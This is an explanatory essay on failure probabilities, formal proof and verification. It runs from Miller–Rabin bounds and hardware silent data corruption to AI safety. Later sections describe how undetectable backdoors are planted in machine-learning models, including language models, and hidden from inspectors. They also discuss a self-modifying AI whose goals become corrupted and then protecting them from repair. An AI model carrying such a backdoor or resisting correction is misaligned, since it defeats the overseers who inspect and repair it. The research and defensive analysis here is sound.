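The bound holds for every input because the theorem covers every composite number and the chance comes from the program's choice of bases. Rabin pointed out that the bound requires no averaging over different values of *n*, so there are no numbers on which the method does badly. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the operational profile, which can invalidate a test result.

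The bound describes the procedure, which with 50 rounds makes on average at most one mistake in 2^100 uses. Rabin warned that it makes no sense to say a particular number is prime with probability 1 − 2^-100 because it passed, since the number either is prime or isn't. The chance that an accepted number is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested. About one in 710 odd numbers of 2,048 bits is prime. If a program draws such numbers at random and tests each with 40 rounds, an accepted number is composite with probability at most about 6 × 10^-22.

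For most composite numbers, the test errs far less often than the bound allows. In Rabin's runs, the first or second base always exposed a composite number. But he also gave examples close to the worst case, such as 652,969,351, which almost a quarter of bases fail to expose. He ran the program on 2^*p* − 1 for every prime *p* below 500, mainly to see whether it worked, and it made no mistakes. There are 95 such numbers, so the 3/*n* rule would give a bound of about 3%, but Rabin took the error probability from the theorem.

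### When the bases aren't random enough

*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examines how well real software follows the theorem when an attacker chooses the number. Some messaging programs receive their primes from a server, so a dishonest server could send a carefully built composite number instead and then read the messages.

The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, advertised an error probability below 2^-80 for its primality test. Albrecht and colleagues built 2,048-bit composite numbers that it accepted as prime one time in 16, the highest error rate possible with two rounds. OpenSSL used fewer rounds for larger numbers because a large composite number chosen at random almost always fails immediately. The advertised figure was therefore correct for random numbers but not for numbers chosen by an attacker. Because the developers had saved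 time by relying on an average over inputs, the error probability again depended on the operational profile.

GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, always started its random number generator in the same state, so an attacker could work out in advance which bases it would use. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite number that GMP accepted as prime every time with up to 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. By the theorem, the chance of this with random bases is at most about one in a billion. Several other libraries picked their bases from a fixed list of primes, and some composite numbers passed with every base on the list, however many rounds the user asked for.

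These cases are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the program draws each base at random from the whole range. Several developers changed their code after hearing about the results. Massimo and Paterson later designed a test that takes only the number as input, so programmers can't choose too few rounds (*A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, 2020). Its error probability is at most 2^-128 for every input, the same bound as 64 rounds of Miller–Rabin.

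### Hardware errors

The theorem also assumes that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Beame's lecture slides, *Randomized Algorithms*, treat an error probability of 2^-100 as practically zero because a hardware fault is more likely. Rabin made much the same point in 1980. Measurements of machine errors are now available to compare with the theorem.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has a manufacturing defect that makes it produce wrong results while the program finishes normally and nothing indicates an error. In Google's tests, the median rate for such chips was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks.

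If we treat the median as an average, a randomly chosen chip gives about 8 × 10^-7 wrong outputs per hour. If a primality test with 40 rounds takes a tenth of a second, the chance that this type of defect corrupts it is about 2 × 10^-11, which is almost 30 trillion times the 8 × 10^-25 from the theorem. Most such errors would not make a composite number pass, because a corrupted remainder is unlikely to equal 1 or *n* − 1. But even if only one in a million did, the hardware would still be over 20 million times as likely as an unlucky choice of bases to cause a wrong answer. On these figures, adding more rounds stops helping at between 18 and 28 rounds.

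Running the test again on a second chip is a better remedy. The probability that two randomly chosen chips would both spoil the test is about 5 × 10^-22. If the same chip does both runs, the probability is at least a thousand times higher, because only one chip has to be defective. Mitra and colleagues confirmed that defective chips make errors repeatedly, so a single defective chip is a common cause of errors in everything that runs on it.

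Even without a second chip, the calculation is much better than testing. Supporting a failure probability of 2 × 10^-11 by testing alone would require about 130 billion failure-free runs, which would take one processor over 400 years.

Some primality tests never err if the hardware works correctly. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published one in 2002, and *Four primality testing algorithms* gives a full proof that it is correct. Albrecht and colleagues note that such tests tend to be slow and that few people use them in practice. Avoiding them seems reasonable, since switching to one would remove an error probability of 8 × 10^-25 and leave the 2 × 10^-11 from the hardware. A slower test would also make a hardware error more likely because it runs for longer.

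### Proving that a program is correct

A formal proof can remove the program's own errors entirely. The following method multiplies two whole numbers, *A* and *B*, using only halving, doubling and adding. The program starts with *a* = *A*, *b* = *B* and a running total *r* = 0. As long as *a* is above zero, it repeats one step. If *a* is odd, it adds *b* to *r*. Then it halves *a*, rounding down, and doubles *b*. When *a* reaches zero, *r* is the answer. For 13 × 11, it goes through these values:

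| Steps done | *a* | *b* | *r* | *r* + *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 143 |
| 1 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 143 |
| 2 | 3 | 44 | 11 | 143 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 55 | 143 |
| 4 | 0 | 176 | 143 | 143 |

The last column never changes. A property that stays true at every step is called an invariant, and here the invariant is that *r* + *a* × *b* equals *A* × *B*. It holds at the start, when *r* is zero. If *a* is even, halving *a* and doubling *b* leaves their product the same. If *a* is odd, rounding down lowers the product by *b*, but the program has just added *b* to *r*. So the invariant holds after every step, for any numbers. When *a* reaches zero, *a* × *b* is zero, so *r* must equal *A* × *B*. Each step at least halves *a*, so it must reach zero, in at most 32 steps for 32-bit numbers.

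This short argument covers all 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers. If a saboteur added a line that made the program give a wrong answer for just one pair, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting that pair. A proof checker would reject the old proof straight away, because the proof has to cover every line and the new line breaks the invariant.

But the argument assumes that numbers can grow without limit. On a machine that keeps only the last 32 bits of each number, the program calculates 65,536 × 65,536 as 0, because the correct answer, 2^32, ends in 32 zeros in binary. The programmer can fix this by including the storage size in the model. If the inputs have 32 bits and the machine stores 64, neither *b* nor *r* gets too big to store, and the proof works again.

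The proof still depends on the chip adding and doubling correctly. Engineers can extend the proof to the chip's design by showing that the design carries out each instruction as described. Hunt's *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems* describes such a proof for a processor design of 3,300 lines, and that proof also works by establishing an invariant. But it covers only the design, and a defective chip can fail even if its design is correct. A proof therefore rules out one cause of failure, and the engineer still has to add up the chances of the others to get a failure probability.

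### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's worry about self-modifying AI is a calculation of the same type. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code *n* times, and each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals. The probability that all the rewrites go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one corruption is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a billion rewrites, this gives:

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Chance of at least one in a billion rewrites |
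|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 99.995% |
| 10^-9 | 63% |
| 10^-10 | 9.5% |
| 10^-11 | 1% |
| 10^-12 | 0.1% |

Testing can't show that *p* is small enough. To keep the total risk at 1%, *p* has to be about 0.01/*n*. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300*n* rewrites without a failure, which is 300 times as many as the AI will ever make.

In the 2013 thread on Fox and Sotala's post, Yudkowsky proposed removing this independent chance by design. He thought this looked possible because the rewriting at first takes place inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic, so exact methods can work.

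The chance of failure can be above zero if it is small enough. If each rewrite were as reliable as a primality test with 40 rounds, the total risk over a billion rewrites would be about 10^-15. But Rabin could calculate his bound because "prime" has an exact definition, and nobody has given a comparably exact definition of the goals an AI should keep.

Hardware also adds to the risk. One commenter in the thread thought it would be foolish to run even a formally proven AI on ordinary hardware, since a single flipped bit in memory might change its goals. Google's figures allow a rough estimate of this risk. Suppose that checking a rewrite takes a tenth of a second, that each check runs on a randomly chosen chip, and, very pessimistically, that every wrong output corrupts the AI's goals. The total risk over a billion rewrites is then about 2%.

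Other commenters objected to the argument itself. One pointed out that if the original designers miss a flaw, the fourth or tenth generation of the system may still find and fix it. Another argued that the errors can't be independent, because either the design has a flaw that keeps causing trouble or it doesn't.

Dependence between errors can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose a single chip checks all billion rewrites, which takes about three years. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the chip is defective, in which case it will make about 23 errors in that time. Otherwise it will make none of this type. The total risk is therefore about 0.1%, compared with 2% when the checks run on many different chips. In ARC's example, a common cause made failure much more likely because all three conditions had to hold together. Here a single error is enough to do the damage, so the risk is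 lower when the errors are concentrated in a few systems.

Dependence also means that past successes are evidence that later rewrites will go well. If the first ten rewrites go well, a flaw that causes a failure every few rewrites becomes much less likely. But ten successes provide almost no evidence about a flaw that causes a failure once in a billion rewrites.

Correction can matter just as much. Suppose *p* is 10^-9, and each rewrite after a corruption has a one in 1,000 chance of repairing it. In the long run, the AI's goals will then be corrupt only about a millionth of the time. But a billion rewrites will still produce about one corruption on average, so repair doesn't help if the AI can do irreversible harm before its goals are repaired.

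One commenter replied that the flaw may affect the part of the AI that decides which changes are good, so the AI might fail to recognise the bug or might introduce more. Another thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would help prevent corruption because it would want to keep its current goals. This seems right until the AI is corrupted, but after that the same motive would lead it to protect its new goals from repair.

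The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that failure is close to certain, since that only follows if the errors are independent and permanent. But the risk may still be large. Anyone who argues that it is small because errors are dependent or get corrected has to show from the design that errors are rare across whole systems, or that something the corruption can't reach will repair them in time.

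### When a calculation can beat a test

An engineer can choose between a calculation and a test by adding up the probabilities of everything that could make the system fail and comparing the total with the 3/*n* from the test. Some of these probabilities are hard to estimate, including the probability of a mistake in the calculation itself. The calculation is worth more than the test only if it meets the following conditions.

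1. The specification has to cover the harm. The proof about the multiplication program doesn't cover its running time, for example. The program does an extra addition whenever *a* is odd, so someone who times it can learn something about *A*. If *A* is a secret key, the program may leak part of the secret while getting every answer right.

2. Engineers have to know the failure rates of the parts, under the conditions in which they will use them. A rough figure is often good enough, as in ARC's example.

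3. If the calculation multiplies probabilities, independence has to come from the way the designers built the system. Fresh random draws can provide it, and physical separation can help to provide it for hardware. Having different people write the programs doesn't, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

4. Somebody has to have measured the hardware error rate. Mitra and colleagues found between 318 and 1,857 silently failing chips per million across eleven types of machine, and they consider these lower bounds. The kind of error matters too. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre graphics processor, the type of chip that developers use to train language models. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed only a single bit. A calculation that assumes single flips would therefore leave out most of them.

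5. The system in use has to be the one that the engineers analysed. Even a small edit to a program can invalidate its proof. According to Lean (2026), a presentation on the proof assistant of that name, an automatic solver called Z3 caught thousands of bugs at Microsoft, but its proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits broke them. There can also be a gap between a design and the physical product. Slides from the University of Texas (2015) describe a processor with a proved circuit design, which the manufacturer turned into a chip layout using conventional design software.

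6. The inputs have to stay within the model, including inputs that an attacker chooses. With properly random bases, an attacker can give the Miller–Rabin test the worst number there is and still has a chance of at most 4^-*k*. But the model treats the number as the only input. Silent errors also depend on a chip's voltage and temperature, so the bound doesn't protect against an attacker who can change those.

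## Arbitrary code: what can still be predicted without running it

Every calculation so far relied on a structure that somebody had designed. Arbitrary code comes with no such structure, and Rice's theorem limits what anyone can work out about it in advance. No procedure can decide for every program whether it multiplies correctly, or whether its answers have any other property that some programs' answers have and others' lack.

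### What Rice's theorem rules out

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. No procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program.

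Suppose someone had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly. To find out whether a program Q halts, they could write a new program that takes two numbers, runs Q, ignores its output, and then multiplies the numbers. The new program multiplies correctly if Q halts and never gives an answer if Q runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Similar constructions work for every other property the theorem covers.

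The theorem still allows many kinds of checking. We can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't apply here because the question is about how the program runs and not only about its answers. A search that tries more and more inputs, with more and more time for each, will eventually find a wrong answer if there is one, but it can never confirm that there are none. A checker can be right about many programs if it may answer "don't know" about the rest. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as the earlier one about multiplication by halving and doubling.

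In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. They considered a program that runs another program, Q, and then does something harmful. If Q itself does no harm, the whole program is safe only if Q never halts, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe. This doesn't rule out guaranteeing the safety of a particular AI, which is only one program. They therefore also assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own work, in which case guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program.

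Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed this argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They compared it to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though Pythagoras's theorem can be proved. Engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs but can still do everything people find useful. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on.

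CSER seems clearly right about the theorem. Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable limits. The designers of an operating system can prove that no program running on it can write to protected memory, because the proof depends on the barrier, not on what the program does. But CSER also conceded that an AI may be too complex to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

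### Choosing what to build

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro base a plan on the designer's freedom. They want people to run powerful AI only as code that comes with a proof, so they don't need a method that can verify all software. They expect that this code generally won't be a neural network, because networks seem too messy to verify, but networks could help find the algorithms and proofs.

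Checking a proof is easy, and a complete checker for one proof language takes only 300 lines of code, but finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make the search easier by splitting it up. Finding a proof of 100 binary symbols by brute force means trying up to 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. If the proof consists of two separate halves, each has only 2^50 candidates, for a total of about 2 × 10^15. This works for a program whose parts have their own specifications. Good programmers write programs that way, but arbitrary code may not have such parts.

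In *Machines that Halt*, Melo and colleagues later proposed building AI only from parts that provably halt and are provably aligned, meaning that they do what people want. If the parts run one after another, or repeat a number of times fixed in advance, the whole system also halts. But it may not be aligned, even if every part is. For example, a part that reads medical records for a doctor and a part that publishes text on a website may both meet their specifications, but together they could publish the records. The designer therefore also has to prove that the combination is aligned.

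Rice's problem remains even if the program is guaranteed to halt. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run Q for *n* steps, and give a wrong answer if Q has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is correct for every *n* only if Q never halts. So nobody has a general method for checking programs that always halt, either.

### Programs with a time limit

The problem becomes decidable if one fixed time limit applies to all inputs. A program that stops within *T* steps can read at most *T* bits, so there are finitely many cases, and a checker can try them all. But a program with 100-bit inputs has 2^100 cases, which would take 40 trillion years to check at a billion a second.

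Tegmark and Omohundro base an argument for proof on the fact that every computer has a finite number of states. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, if a safety property of such a machine has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The logic is correct, but the proof that exists may be little more than a list of all 2^100 cases. Engineers who fail to find a proof that is practical to check therefore haven't shown that the system is unsafe. If it is unsafe, an attacker may have to search for just as long to find the violation.

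For programs with a time limit, failure can also be easier to prove than correctness. An input that makes a program fail is a short proof that it can fail, but a program that never fails may have no short proof of that. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where "yes" has a short proof, and coNP is the class where "no" does. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, then for any fixed proof system, some programs with a time limit never fail but have no short proof of it in that system.

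DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, notes that the number of such truths grows exponentially with the length of the statement. Adding axioms doesn't remove them unless the axioms contain about as much text as the statements to be proved. Simple building blocks don't necessarily help either. According to *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013), deciding whether two reversible circuits do the same thing is as hard as any problem in coNP, even though no step in such a circuit loses information and one can always work backwards from output to input.

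These results are about worst cases. Chip makers have routinely used automatic solvers to check their designs since about 2000, even though the general problem those solvers address is one of the hardest in NP. The solvers succeed because people design chips deliberately, which creates regularities that the solvers can often use.

### Code that looks random

Prediction is hardest when a function behaves like a random table. Suppose a separate toss of a biased coin decides whether the program fails on each of the 2^100 inputs. If the bias is unknown, an engineer can only look up entries and count failures. Each entry gives some information about the bias but none specific to any other entry, so sampling, with its bound of 3/*n*, is about the best anyone can do.

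No computer could store a table that long, but a short program can imitate one. Consider a program that fails whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 40 zero bits. SHA-256 is a standard function whose output nobody knows how to predict except by computing it. Anyone who reads the code can therefore estimate how many inputs fail, but not which ones without trying them. If the bits of the hash behave like fair coin flips, the failure probability is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. The actual failure rate over all 2^100 inputs would typically differ from this estimate by only about a billionth of its value. A tester would need about a trillion runs, on average, to see the first failure.

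ARC gives the example of estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Factoring 10,000 of them, chosen at random, gives the answer to within about half a percentage point. Alternatively, one can presume that even and odd are equally likely and that the results for different numbers are independent. The estimate is then one half, with a typical error of about 0.0015 percentage points. Checking 10,000 numbers hardly changes this estimate, because they are only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Sampling would need about a billion draws to reach the same accuracy.

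Mathematicians have proved that even and odd are equally common in the long run, but they haven't proved the independence. ARC presumes it until someone gives an argument against it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes this presumption as the basis of ARC's work on estimation without proof. The presumption is reasonable for prime numbers, which nobody chose to mislead us, but riskier for code, where someone may have deliberately hidden a pattern.

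### Hidden triggers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. It can then sell this service to applicants.

One of their methods works for any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine that looks for a valid signature in the application and changes the decision if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm that only runs the programs can find an input on which the altered program and the original differ. The bank's tests would correctly show that the backdoor almost never affects ordinary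 applicants, but it would still work every time for the company's customers. An engineer who reads the code could notice the signature check, but still couldn't forge a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found ways to hide a backdoor from someone who has the training data and all the weights. These work for simple networks with one hidden layer of random numbers. The company uses the agreed training method and the bank's data, but picks the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. No efficient algorithm can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, assuming that certain problems are hard. For one type of network, these are lattice problems, whose hardness modern cryptography also relies on. For another, the problem is finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

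This makes it difficult to certify that a network is robust, meaning that tiny changes to the input never change its answer. Suppose a training method produces robust networks and someone can plant such a backdoor in them. An efficient checker that examines only the finished network can't distinguish the robust networks from the backdoored ones. If it approves the robust ones, it also approves networks in which a tiny change to any input can flip the answer.

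The results on networks have limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the method for hiding the backdoor from someone with the weights needs a single layer with a known random distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't test it on any real architecture. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious weakness in the version that relies on lattice problems. The backdoor is still undetectable, but someone without the key can efficiently manipulate the network even better than the key holder can.

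Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks. Its owner knows a secret list of numbers that can be added to an input while barely changing the output, so two very different images might count as a match. Without the secret, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoor requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range.

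The backdoor is also hidden from inspectors with unlimited computing time, because backdoored and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution. The proof limits the difference between these distributions to roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring slowly growing factors. This guarantees a difference of at most 1% only if the first layer compresses its input about 10,000 times, far more than most networks do.

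Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the idea to arbitrary networks, including language models. This technique scrambles programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Most cryptographers believe the technique is possible, but it is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this construction even the honest models have to contain scrambled circuits, unlike ordinary models.

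Whether a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger also depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only influence the labels on training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training process learns the trigger rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found that as a simple secret trigger became easier to install, it also became easier to reconstruct. When the trigger depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

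This result helps defenders who already have examples of the trigger. Someone trying to predict a failure before it has ever happened has no such examples, and Kaneko doesn't claim that access to the weights will provide them. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and by Bogdanov.

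Clients who control how the code is made can protect themselves from a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed method. This works only if the client already knows how the network should be trained and mainly needs someone else's computers. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but the client has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. More training may not remove a backdoor, since signature-based ones can survive it.

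### Whether striking patterns always have an explanation

Undetectable backdoors show that code can have a structure that nobody but the person who planted it can find. A separate question is whether code can behave in a strikingly regular way with no structure behind it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers doubts that this happens in mathematics. His no-coincidence principle, proposed in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

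He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π. They can't prove this, or even rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 after some point. But such a pattern would need a reason, and the first 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of a pattern. The number e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in a trillion, but number theorists can explain it. The number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms.

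ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits that take 3*n* bits and return 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2^(2*n*) such inputs, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2^-*n* chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^*n*), or about 10^-445 for *n* = 10.

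Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns *n* zeros at the end into *n* ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has it for some reason, and that the reason fits in a short message. More precisely, it conjectures that an efficient checker exists that takes a circuit and a message. For every circuit with the property, the checker accepts some message of reasonable length, but for 99% of random circuits it accepts none.

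ARC chose this property partly because sampling can't determine whether a circuit has it. In an earlier version, the property was that a circuit always outputs 1, and a checker could do well by trying a few random inputs. With the new property and *n* = 100, a random circuit has about 10^30 inputs that violate the property, but a tester would need to try about 10^30 inputs to find one.

The 99% matters because a checker that could never be wrong would imply that NP equals coNP. For any ordinary circuit, there is a reversible one that leaves the last *n* bits alone when the ordinary circuit outputs 1, and flips them otherwise. The reversible circuit has the property exactly when the ordinary one never outputs 1, so with such a checker, "this circuit never outputs 1" would have a short proof whenever it was true. With 99%, the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example,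 a circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property. The checker has to accept this structure as an explanation for the circuits that have the property, so it will also accept it for many that don't. An accepted message is therefore good evidence that a circuit has the property, but it doesn't guarantee it.

*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the 99% version of the conjecture implies versions in which the checker wrongly accepts as small a share of random circuits as one likes.

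DeDeo's hard truths are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks every reason is a short proof than for ARC, whose checker can make mistakes. DeDeo also offers a possible counterexample. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes below *x* for every *x* anyone has checked, but the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must underestimate the number for some larger *x*. DeDeo thinks the enormous size of the first such *x* is a coincidence with no known reason. The counterexample seems weak, because number theorists have a rough explanation of why the formula is usually too high and why exceptions are rare.

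It is also hard to say which coincidences are outrageous enough. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, suggests comparing how unlikely an event is with how many bits it takes to describe. Ten bits can describe 1,024 different possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen for no reason. The principle applies only to coincidences that are much less likely than their description length can account for.

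A trained neural network is a striking coincidence, in that it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights would. If the conjecture is true, there is always an explanation for this, and a program could use the explanation to estimate how often the network will fail in ways that no test has shown, even if the explanation made no sense to a human. ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might stop believing that networks can be explained and change its research direction. But ARC expects that even if the conjecture is true, nobody could prove it from the usual axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

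The conjecture is also only about whether an explanation exists, and finding it may be infeasible. For a backdoored network, the secret key could be a short, complete explanation, but only the attacker has it. ARC accepts that obfuscation could defeat anyone who studies only the finished weights, so it wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

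## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated failure probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and people make mistakes in arguments far more often than once in a billion times. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument is sound. The engineers have calculated P(X | A), the probability of failure if their argument is sound. The probability that the system actually fails is

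P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated chance of failure per use is 10^-18, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it has a serious flaw, and a system with a flawed argument fails in 1% of uses. The possibility of a flaw adds 10^-3 × 10^-2, or 10^-5, to the chance of failure. The total is therefore about 10^-5, which is ten trillion times the calculated figure. If the engineers redesigned the system and calculated 10^-30, the total would still be about 10^-5.

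Doubt about an argument is likely to raise an estimate as low as 10^-18, because almost any value that might replace it is larger. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it, but the correction in those cases is usually too small to matter.

They also applied the formula to their own paper. In their main example, they revise a report's probability from 10^-9 to 10^-6. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two figures is about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

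Ord and colleagues' test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure an argument is right, and Ord and colleagues worked out what follows if it might be wrong. They supposed that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious error, and that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was.

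Nobody had a good reason for any other figure either. The formula's main weakness is that the term that determines the answer is the product of two guesses. Software is an easier case than the collider, because engineers can run a program whose proof might be flawed and see whether it fails.

A second argument for the same conclusion also reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. Mangano's analysis contained three. Black holes from the collider should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely if they can't evaporate. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have created similar ones that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, all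 three would be flawed one time in a billion. But they all rely on current physics and come from the same paper, so they may share a mistake, as programs written from the same specification can.

### How often proofs are wrong

Ord and colleagues based their figure of one in 1,000 partly on retractions. Researchers had found that journals retracted about one in 16,000 papers in a biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher.

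To estimate how often scientists slip in arithmetic, they looked at hospital records, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They guessed that scientists make a mistake in about one in 1,000 simple calculations. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. One safety analysis for an earlier collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%.

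Mathematicians check their arguments more carefully than most people, but they still publish many wrong proofs. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* by Gwern Branwen collects examples, though he admits that his survey is anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. An acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed an error rate of about one in three, and a mathematician whom Sandberg asked guessed that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed. Nobody seems to have measured the rate properly, but all three guesses are far above one in 1,000.

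Theorems are correct much more often than their proofs. When a German publisher prepared the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the mistakes. She repaired every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that couldn't be fixed. In the formula, P(not A) is large for mathematics, but the chance that a theorem is false when its proof is flawed seems fairly small.

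Mathematicians occasionally accept a proof that is wrong. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. MIRI gives a more recent example from cryptography. In 2007 a group of researchers published a new type of digital signature with a four-page proof that it was secure. The proof contained an error, and two years later other researchers showed that the signature was easy to break.

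The cryptographic example is probably a better guide to safety claims than Hilbert's papers are. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have several reasons to believe, whereas engineers try to prove their own product is safe because they need it to be. Sandberg also suspects that experts' sense of what is true works only in their own field, and he sees no sign of a similar sense in risk assessment.

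### What a proof checker removes

A proof checker eliminates most errors of reasoning, but an argument can fail in other ways. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory has to be adequate, the model has to be adequate, and the calculation has to be correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

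For example, if the chance of a problem is 0.01% for the theory, 1% for the model and 1% for the calculation, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed. A proof checker that removed every calculation error would reduce this only to about 1%, because it doesn't check whether the model matches the real system.

Rabin's encryption scheme had a problem of this type. His proof was correct, but it didn't cover attackers who could trick a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Soon after he published it, Ron Rivest pointed out that such an attacker could break the scheme much more easily.

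Hardware errors can also affect the checker. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who considers a famous calculation that took 77 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. He would expect about 40 memory errors in it at a typical error rate for modern memory. He adds that checking a proof by computer can take much longer than doing the same calculation directly, which leaves more time for memory errors. But others have repeated the calculation about five times with identical results, which removes most of the doubt about random errors.

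### A bound of 10^-100

In a June 2013 LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argued that each rewrite of an AI's code adds a separate risk, which statistical tests can't remove but something like mathematical proof might.

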